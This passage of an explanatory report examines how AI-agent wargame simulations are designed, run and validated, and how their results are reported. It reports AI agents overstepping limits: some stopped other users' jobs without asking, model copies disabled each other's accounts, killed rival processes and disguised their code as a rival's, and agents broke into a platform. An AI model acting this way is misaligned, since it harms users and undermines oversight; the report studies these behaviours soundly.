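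In the group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes varied. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Several times per run, some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other directly, though they could still read shared patient notes.

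In the group orders, the agent placing the order often hadn't seen the special request in time. In at least 94 percent of completed runs, the request had been sent to that agent, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns honoured the request, but so did 46 percent of reruns with no change. Without this comparison, a team testing the rule would have credited it with many successes that were due to chance.

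#### Teams with a shared goal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave all the agents the same goal. In one task, they asked the agents for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because catching enough cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average to about $1,445.

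In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

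In the second task, a news recommender had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A tester who had seen only this task would have judged Mythos Preview the safest model to use in teams.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

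Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, give it authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

### How far this applies to opponents

The second study applies most directly inside one headquarters. Suppose Blue uses separate agents to classify ships, assess Red's intentions and write recommendations. Each may do its own job well while none checks whether a recommendation to block Red's boats makes sense given what the radar shows. Blue could address this without Red's cooperation by making one officer or agent responsible for the whole chain. However, all five models in the study came from Anthropic, so Blue would need to test the remedy on its own system.

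The results transfer less well to opponents. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, distinguishes coordination failures from problems caused by agents' conflicting goals. The hospital teams had only coordination failures. The users in *Worse Together* competed for something scarce, so one could gain at another's expense. But their requests left room for compromise, and the best remedies often relied on instructions given to every agent or on a leader, which nobody can appoint over Blue and Red. The rule about reading messages is more promising, since Blue could hold back its own orders until its staff and software had read anything new from Red.

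An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to a crisis. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. In every model version tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Without being instructed to, they disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

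Each model played 120 four-hour episodes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The same conflict can therefore end very differently depending on the model, which is a reason to test several. But Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, which in the strait would be equivalent to firing first and negotiating afterwards. So a truce doesn't mean that the agents were restrained throughout.

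These agents could undo most of the damage and ask a human to step in, and they had no country to defend. The experiment supports including mistaken assumptions of hostility in a crisis model, but it gives no usable rate for them.

### Searching without playing every combination

Suppose a team wants to vary ten factors in the strait. Eight are the reaction coefficient, false-alarm rate, officers' acceptance rate and delegation setting for each side. The other two are the delay in messages between the capitals and the number of fishing boats. With three levels of each factor, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and playing each one 20 times takes about 1.2 million games. Human teams playing one game a day would need more than 3,200 years. Language models playing one game at a time, at five minutes per game, would need about 11 years, and the bill could be very large. Running 74 of the scenarios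 in *Worse Together* once, with separate Opus 5 agents, involves processing about 3.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), or roughly 46 million per scenario.

The equations and simple rules of the strait model cost almost nothing to run, so the search should start there.

#### Covering the space

Playing every combination of three levels is wasteful even when it is feasible, because it tests only three values of each factor. Suppose the two sides have equal coefficients and the team tries 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. The postures settle at level 2 with a coefficient of 0.5 and at level 5 with 0.8, but pass level 10 with 1.1. The outcome changes from peace to shooting somewhere between 0.8 and 1.1, but the team can't tell where.

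A space-filling sample spreads the games more evenly. In the most common version, the Latin hypercube, a team that can run 1,000 games divides each factor's range into 1,000 slices and uses every slice once, in random combinations. The same 1,000 games then cover 1,000 different values of Red's coefficient and 1,000 different false-alarm rates. For settings with only three options, such as delegation, the team uses each option in about a third of the games. After the first pass, the team adds games where neighbouring points had different outcomes. For equal coefficients and a 30-day crisis, this would locate the change in outcome at about 0.905.

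Another method that needs few games, which Richard and colleagues recommend for systems of several agents, is to choose the games so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. About 15 games can do this for ten factors with three levels each. The method relies on failures depending on only one or two factors, and they caution that nobody has established this for AI agents. Fifteen games can include at most 1,800 of the 3,240 possible three-way combinations, so they could easily miss a disaster that requires a particular combination of three settings.

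#### Finding which factors matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the outcome changes when an input changes. The simplest version changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, which can mislead when factors interact. If Blue's coefficient is 0.5, raising Red's from 0.7 to 1.1 moves Red's final posture from 2.6 to 4.7, and neither side fires. If Blue's coefficient is 0.9, Red ends at a posture of 4.6 when its own coefficient is 0.7, but opens fire on day 10 when it is 1.1. A team that tested only the first case would dismiss Red's coefficient as a minor factor.

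A better analysis varies all the factors at once and estimates how much of the variation in outcomes each one explains, alone and in combination with others. Factors that hardly matter either way can stay fixed in the later, more expensive games.

#### Automated search for bad outcomes

A space-filling sample may still miss a disaster that requires an unlucky sequence of events. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that a learning program chooses disturbances, such as bad weather or sensor noise, and the simulator reports whether the system failed. The program earns a higher reward for failures caused by more probable disturbances, and it doesn't need to see inside the system. An early application tested a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions by searching for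 the most likely flight paths that still led to one.

In the strait, the program could control which boats Blue's software mislabels and which messages arrive late. Suppose one route to shooting requires false alarms on three particular days, each with a 10 percent chance. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Another requires one lost message, with a 2 percent chance, and one false alarm, for a probability of 0.2 percent. The program should rank the second route higher because it is more likely, and an officer should address it first for the same reason.

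This kind of search can keep finding the same failure. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes how researchers working on cars, aircraft and autonomous ferries have moved from looking for any failure to looking for a variety of them. For the strait, a team could reward the program for reaching level 10 in a way it had not used before.

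The search shows that a path to disaster exists and how likely the disturbances along it are under the model's assumptions. The share of searches that end in shooting does not measure the risk of shooting, because the program was trying to cause it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related point about experts who try to provoke harmful answers from a model. A hundred attempts by one expert, each adapted to the last, count as a single trial.

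#### From the cheap model to human teams

The budget for the whole search might look like this:

| Players | Cases | Runs of each | Total games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and fixed rules | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | Find where outcomes change sharply |
| Language models | 100 | 30 | 3,000 | See whether those changes survive richer behaviour |
| Human teams with AI advisers | 4 | 5 | 20 | See what people do at the turning points |

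Most of the 100 cases run with language models should be ones where small changes in the inputs sharply change the equation-based model's outcome. Perhaps 30 should be ones where that model predicts calm, because a language model might produce an ultimatum that the equations cannot represent, and a team that replays only the dangerous cases would never see it.

The replays need fresh random events. If 100 settings all have the same true shooting rate of 5 percent and each is played 20 times, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one will show four or more shootings and so look at least four times as dangerous as it is. A new set of runs will usually expose the mistake. The team should also repeat one unchanged setting many times to learn how much results vary by chance. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the effects claimed for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating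 agents were smaller than this ordinary variation.

When shooting is rare, the team can save games partway through and restart them. Suppose 10 percent of games reach level 5, 20 percent of those go on to level 7, and 10 percent of those end in shooting. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2 percent, so 600 complete games would produce about one shooting. If the team instead plays 200 games from the start, 200 from a random selection of saved games at level 5 and 200 from saved games at level 7, it can expect about 20 of the first group to reach level 5, 40 of the second to reach level 7 and 20 of the third to end in shooting, which is enough to roughly estimate the probability of each step. The saved games should come from many different runs, or the team will be replaying one unusual crisis.

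The human teams should get cases where the answer would change a decision. Good choices include a case where the equations predict calm but the language-model runs lead to fighting, and one where changing Blue's delegation setting prevents shooting. With only five games per case, the main findings will be how the officers used the advice and what they thought Red was doing. Even if nobody fires in any of the five, the true rate of firing could be as high as 45 percent.

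### What more runs can and cannot fix

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. If shooting breaks out in 30 percent of 20 runs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. With 80 runs it is about 10 points, and with 320 it is about 5.

More runs don't correct a mistake that every run shares. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scales, which adds the same few ounces however often he weighs the steak. The same applies to a wrong guess about Red's software, a move missing from the list of options, or a game that ends before the problem appears. For example, ten thousand runs with Red's coefficient set to 0.8 won't show what Red would do at 1.1.

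#### When nothing goes wrong

If 300 independent runs end without a shot, the true rate of shooting could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no shooting in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, which is the usual limit for calling a result implausible. Statisticians estimate the highest plausible rate by dividing 3 by the number of runs, a shortcut called the rule of three.

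| Runs without shooting | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One percent may sound reassuring, but over 20 such crises it adds up to an 18 percent chance of at least one shooting.

Kaur asks how much a clean result, meaning a set of runs with no disasters, should change somebody's mind. Suppose Blue's planners want to know whether a new setting has cut the disaster rate from 1 percent of runs to 0.5 percent. A clean set of 300 runs is about 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is useful evidence. If the question is whether the rate has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the same result is only 1.16 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is almost no evidence. For the rarest disasters, planners will learn more by finding and blocking the routes that lead to them than by counting peaceful games.

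#### When nearly everything goes wrong

In Payne's tournament, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games, or 95 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 76 to 99.9 percent. If the true rate were 76 percent, about one tournament in 40 would still have at least 20 such games.

The interval also assumes that the games were independent and that any new games would resemble them. Only three models took part, all under the same scoring rules, so the interval describes a repeat of that tournament better than it describes language models in general.

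#### Many runs of a few models

Runs of the same model tend to resemble each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on one model chose the same name for a new branch of a shared project. The within-model correlation measures this resemblance in a game's outcomes. A value of 0 means that the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the outcome of another run of the same model, and a value of 1 means that every run of a model ends the same way.

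Suppose a team plays 1,000 games, 200 with each of five models, and the correlation is 0.2. The standard correction gives the number of independent games that would carry the same information about models in general:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per model − 1) × correlation)

effective runs = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.2) = 1,000 ÷ 40.8 ≈ 25

Doubling the total to 2,000 games leaves the effective sample size at about 25, and further runs of the same five models cannot raise it above that. Spreading the original 1,000 games over 50 models would raise it to about 208. There may not be 50 suitable models, but adding even a few would increase the effective sample size more than thousands of repeats would.

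The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises against putting the effective number into an exact confidence interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Counting models is a simpler way to get a clean result. If five randomly chosen models never start a war, as many as 45 percent of all such models could still start one, because the chance of picking five that don't would then be 5 percent.

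The effect can be large in real data. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated mental health patients, reports that treating its 28,800 model outputs as interchangeable would make the standard errors four to seven times too small. Standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so those outputs carried about as much information as 590 to 1,800 independent ones.

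In Chupilkin's games about attacking or waiting, the outcome depended even more on which model was playing. Of the two-player games, 80 had no messages and no known end. His percentages for each model imply that GPT-5 had wars in 19 of its 20 games, Gemini in 18, GPT-5 Mini in 15 and Claude Sonnet in none. The correlation between games played by the same model is about 0.7, so the 80 games are worth only about six independent ones. Leaving out Sonnet raises the war rate from 65 to 87 percent.

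But his comparison between conditions is much more reliable. A known last round raised the war rate in all four models. An unusually warlike model is warlike in both conditions, so much of its bias cancels in the comparison. This is a strong reason to play all four versions of the delegation game with every model and to report the interaction separately for each.

With so few models, standard significance tests can still give too many false positives. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, models) for the common statistical correction. With 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. A team with only five models would do better to show all five results side by side than to rely on a single significance test.

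## Judging whether the results apply to a real crisis

Running a game many times with many models can show how often shooting breaks out in it, but not whether a real crisis would unfold the same way. Engineers can check a simulated bridge against real bridges that stood or fell. No nuclear powers with AI-advised headquarters have fought a war that would allow a similar comparison. The nearest case may be the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, report that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94 percent, but they cite no record of how such software affected either side's decisions. A team therefore has to test each part of its game separately.

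### Replaying past crises

One way to test a simulation is to replay a real crisis and see whether it ends the same way, but language models have been trained on accounts of past crises and may repeat the known outcome. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks, describe a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

In *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), language models replayed the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The simulation ended peacefully but with tense relations, as the real crisis did. This match is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers' original request named the crisis, they adjusted the instructions after seeing results, and the design has a supervising model inject a "correction event" whenever a run strays from the storyline. The players' decisions scored 53.5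 for similarity to the historical ones on one automatic measure and 72.5 on another. When the researchers made Kennedy a consistent hardliner, the simulation ended in limited fighting, yet the scores fell only to 50.9 and 66.3, so these measures barely distinguish peace from fighting and can't show that a replay is accurate.

One remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that this didn't work in a test of nine models on 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If it had worked, a model would have done equally well on questions settled before its training ended and on those settled afterwards.

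Another remedy is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model whose training text ends in that year and which assigns increasingly low probability to descriptions of later events. A team could use it to replay the crisis of July 1914 with little risk of hindsight. But the results would describe a small model trained on old text, which is quite different from the system Blue's headquarters will use.

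A model that can't know the outcome can still do better than guessing. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Models trained only on earlier text still scored up to 0.64, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, because they had learned general patterns about dates and eras. A model could use a similar shortcut with crises, because most end without a war. If 90 out of 100 past crises ended peacefully, a model that always predicts peace will be right 90 percent of the time, so a replay has to beat that figure rather than 50 percent.

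The cleanest test uses a crisis that began after the model's training ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the war in the Middle East that began in late February 2026. They picked 11 moments from its first days, gave the models only the news available at each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many parties. That weakness matters for the strait, where nearly everything depends on signals. The models also expected the war to be contained quickly at first, then moved towards expecting a long one.

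This method has its own hindsight bias, because Li and colleagues chose the moments partly by asking five people in the region what they remembered most vividly. People remember the days when something happened, so a model that always predicts dramatic events would do well. The test also measures how well a model forecasts other people's decisions, whereas wargame designers need to know how it would make or influence decisions. The test won't work on the next generation of models, because their training data will include accounts of the war.

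Payne answers the related objection that his models were only imitating the Cold War. He points out that the same historical framing produced very different behaviour, that each model played both sides, and that no Cold War precedent would predict escalation to strategic nuclear war within four or five turns. This is a good reply to the charge that the models followed a particular historical script, but it does not show that the games are realistic, because a departure from history can just as easily be a mistake.

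League and Dawson propose a direct way to measure whether a model is reciting history. A team would start with the exact historical record and change it step by step until the model's decisions no longer match what happened. For the Cuban crisis, it might first rename the countries, then move the missiles to another island, then remove most of them. If the model still orders a blockade when few missiles remain, it is reciting the historical response.

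### Checking the parts against recorded incidents

Many of the events in such a crisis have happened before, even though the crisis as a whole has no precedent. For example, warning systems have raised false alarms that officers dismissed, and some armed forces have recorded how many there were.

American officers held 3,703 routine conferences to assess warning data between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to assess a possible threat to North America, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate's armed services committee. Four incidents led to a second-level conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a third-level conference, which includes the president.

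A modeller can compare these figures with the simulated headquarters. If Blue's staff send half of their suspicious alarms to a senior commander, while the real officers sent about one in 37, the modeller needs to explain the difference. It may be reasonable, since the real officers were working in peacetime and could check satellite data against radar data. But the figures provide almost no evidence about the last step, because four cases without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53 percent.

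Even official counts differ. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists five second-level conferences in the same period because it includes one on 6 June 1980 that the senators leave out. The senators also found that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of false data caused by computer and communications faults. Officials guessed that such false data appeared two or three times a year.

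A team can't confirm an error rate with the same records it used to set that rate, so it makes sense to keep some incidents back for the test. Even if every part of the model matches the records, the model may still be wrong about the crisis, because escalation towards shooting depends on how strongly the two sides react to each other, and no archive gives a value for how strongly Red reacts.

### Asking experts

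An AI played Russia in the Arctic game of November 2025. The National Security Institute asked the NATO attachés who had taken part, and Russia specialists who had not, to judge its performance. They recognised its methods as Russian but said several things were missing, including private contacts between heads of state, fear of humiliation, and sudden moves out of proportion to the provocation.

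These complaints were useful because the institute could check them against its instructions to the AI. The instructions gave Putin's regime the greatest weight in decisions but didn't describe how Putin himself behaves under pressure. Under them, the AI also had to give two or three sentences of rationale each turn but didn't have to list the alternatives it had rejected, so reviewers often couldn't tell why it had made a move. The institute now recommends recording those alternatives.

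Experts are better at finding faults in a simulation than at confirming that it has none. They recognise behaviour that resembles past crises, but a crisis between AI-advised headquarters may look different. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) similarly concludes that, for simulations of the past, expert opinion is desirable but not sufficient, and researchers still have to compare their results with surviving records.

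The same paper relays six requirements for simulations with language models, which reviewers of a strait game could check. The simulated people should differ from one another, interact freely and remember earlier turns. The instructions should not determine the outcome, the players should not be able to guess the hypothesis, and the researchers should compare the results with real data. Guo and colleagues' correction events are hard to reconcile with the requirement that instructions not determine the outcome. A briefing that mentions a study of "AI escalation" would let the players guess the hypothesis.

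### Comparing different kinds of game

If a game with officers and a game with language models produce the same result, the result is less likely to come from a fault in either. But a team has to know how much agreement to expect by chance. The models that Solopova and colleagues tested made the same choice as students in 16 to 33 percent of second-round decisions. Each menu had three to six options, so a model choosing at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time.

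The 33 percent match is hard to interpret because a single group of students played each country, and a second group might have disagreed with the first just as often. To judge whether 33 percent is low, a team needs to know how often two groups of people match each other.

The two games also have to be independent. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated wars between the United States and China or Russia. A side tended to resort to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, rather than when the state itself was collapsing. Keay's exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold. However, the material he gave the model included insights from wargames, so the model may have been repeating some of what it was given. A cleaner check would withhold the findings of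 the human exercises from the model until both sets of results were complete.

### The dispute over games without people

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Its most valuable product is often the discussion afterwards, when players explain which intelligence they discounted and why. Searching a list of options for the best move is a different activity, even in the same scenario. They would rather use language models to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, help umpires and sort through the notes.

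League and Dawson accept that all-AI games reveal much more about models than about people. But they think people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so a wargame should be a method for studying decision-makers of any kind. They also want critics to compare AI players with human players, who have biases and bad days too, rather than with perfect ones.

Much of this disagreement disappears when the question is about headquarters that use AI advisers. If Blue's adviser is a language model, games played entirely by language models provide evidence about that adviser, but they leave out the officer who might reject its advice.

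Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, is more sceptical. She doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game the way professionals do. In these games, players propose moves and argue about whether they would work. Human players hold grudges, forget things and care about survival, which she thinks makes them resemble the people who run real crises. She also distrusts models that break rules to finish a task, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in 2026. "Ever" is a bold forecast when the technology changes every few months. But she is right that good designers often learn more from how players reached a decision than from how the game ended, and counting outcomes loses that information. She acknowledges that her objection matters less if governments really do hand strategic decisions to software.

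Keay defends these simulations on other grounds, saying that the goal is exploration, not prediction, and that leaders could use AI to map many more routes through a crisis than a few exercises can cover. This goal is much easier for a model to meet, since a route can be worth studying even if nobody knows how likely it is. Yet he also reports that stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining were the most common outcomes and that decisive victories were rare. Those are claims about frequency, and an exploratory goal does not justify applying them outside the simulation.

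Suppose two copies of a language model play the strait with no people involved, and shooting breaks out in 30 of 100 runs. The four positions allow different conclusions:

| Position | What the result supports | What a stronger claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Panda and Reddie | This model often opens fire in this game | Human players, for any claim about commanders |
| League and Dawson | A headquarters that uses this model might receive such advice | Officers working with the model, then tests of other models |
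| Cohen | Very little about a crisis run by people | Human players, and a close look at how they decided |
| Keay, at RUSI | The 30 routes to shooting deserve study | Evidence from outside the simulation about how likely each route is |

None of them allows the conclusion that 30 percent of real crises in the strait would end in shooting.

### From a game's frequency to the world's

People still draw conclusions about real crises from simulated ones. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling, but the first sentence below it refers to threats of nuclear strikes "in 95% of scenarios", meaning Payne's 21 games between three models. A post on the forum LessWrong, titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, bases that claim on three games. Payne's accident rule pushed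 two of them into all-out nuclear war, and a model chose it in the third. A different accident rule could have made all-out war more common by choice than by accident.

Turning 30 percent into a real probability would take at least two more numbers, and nobody knows either. The first is how often disputes become as tense as the situations in which designers start their games. If only one in 50 does, 30 percent of those cases is 0.6 percent of all disputes. The second is how much readier players are to act than real leaders, a bias that League and Dawson describe as strong. If real commanders would open fire a third as often as players do, the figure falls to 0.2 percent. Both adjustments are invented, and AI-advised commanders might even fire more readily than the players. Comparisons between delegation settings are safer, because a bias that affects every version partly cancels out.

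### When planners learn the wrong lesson

A simulation can also affect a crisis by influencing the people who watched it. Nazir and Imtiaz call this "synthetic foresight". In their example, an AI identifies a pre-emptive strike as the best move in six out of ten simulations, and planners let that number influence how they assess a real threat. The example is hypothetical, and they don't measure the effect. But games do change how people think. Rautenbach reports that Proud Prophet shocked its players, although the lesson in that case was caution.

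The strait model shows how the opposite lesson could become self-fulfilling. Suppose both sides have reaction coefficients of 0.8 and have settled at level 5. Blue's planners then watch a hundred simulations in which Red keeps attacking, and tell their staff to respond more firmly, which raises Blue's coefficient to 1.1. Red's coefficient is still 0.8, but Blue passes level 10 on the seventh day, and the planners would probably conclude that the simulations had been right about Red.

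A long series of peaceful runs could also make planners slow to notice a real attack. An organiser can test for either effect by asking planners to estimate the chance of shooting before they see the simulations and again a month later. If their estimates have moved towards the frequency of shooting in the game, and they have learned nothing else about Red since, the game has changed their estimates without providing evidence for the change.

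### When an exercise enters a live system

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared as a mass Soviet attack on computer screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The main official account is a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*.

According to Brown, the staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they correctly began the procedures for a real one. Within a minute, officers there and at two other command centres noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing. The warning satellites did not confirm the attack either. A second-level conference judged the attack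 false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then air defence fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

Other accounts differ in some details. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes between when the test data appeared and when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way, perhaps because it times a different decision. Newspapers at the time reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. According to the Archive, software for testing the computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

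Brown concluded that the system had worked, since people caught the error before it could spread. That is a fair judgment of this incident, but the alarm came in peacetime, and the officers had sensors that were independent of the faulty display. After press reports of the incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". During a crisis, Soviet officers might have had to work out what the American aircraft were doing while the alarm was still going on.

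The remedy was to physically separate testing from the main system. Brown reported a ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and GAO describes the separate test centre that followed, which cost $16 million.

Keeping exercise material separate from real reports is harder when the material is text and AI tools pass it on. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical exercise that includes an invented missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second puts the summary in a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" disappears along the way, and an officer receives three reports that seem to confirm one another. According to the article, there is no known case in which AI has caused this. However, the false report about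 the Chinese ship in 2026 gained credibility in much the same way when software rewrote it in a standard format.

Eurasia Review recommends labels that stay attached through every summary and export, and exercise accounts that expire and have no authority to issue real orders. It also recommends testing these barriers by deliberately removing labels and checking what gets through. An "exercise only" instruction in the prompt is not a barrier, because the systems that receive the output may never receive it.

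### What a report has to disclose

The team's report should contain enough information for a reader to correct a newspaper headline about the strait such as "AI advisers take Blue and Red to war in 30 percent of crises".

| Item | What the invented team discloses | Effect on the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | One dated version of one commercial model played both sides | Rivals with different systems might behave differently |
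| Prompts | Full text, in English, presenting the crisis as an academic game | Other wording or another language might change the rate |
| Objectives | Both sides must control the strait by day 14 | The goal and deadline may have caused the shooting |
| Menus | Raise, hold or lower the posture, with no messages | Neither side could explain a mistake |
| Delegation settings | Both sides act unless stopped, and a rule that never cancels replaces the officer | The models were commanders, not advisers |
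| Independent runs | 100 completed runs | The rate is fairly precise, but for one model only |
| Failed runs | 20 more, in which the model refused or gave unreadable orders | The rate could be anywhere from 25 to 42 percent |

The range in the last row comes from counting all 20 failed runs first as peaceful (30 ÷ 120) and then as shootings (50 ÷ 120). Refusals are decisions not to shoot, but they are easy to leave out because they look like technical faults. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, while all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A team that rewrites its prompt until the refusals stop has changed what it is measuring, and should publish the earlier prompts too.

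The order of the menu options also belongs in the report, since a model may favour whichever comes first. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options between runs. Keeping the model version fixed is harder, because a supplier can update a commercial model during a study. League and Dawson suggest running a model on the team's own computers, but the newest models, which real headquarters may be using, often can't be run that way.

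The word "war" also needs correcting, because the designers counted any run that reached level 10 as a war, even if one patrol boat fired only once. These disclosures would let an editor write a less dramatic but accurate headline, such as "Two copies of one AI model, with nobody checking their orders, opened fire in 30 of 100 completed simulations".
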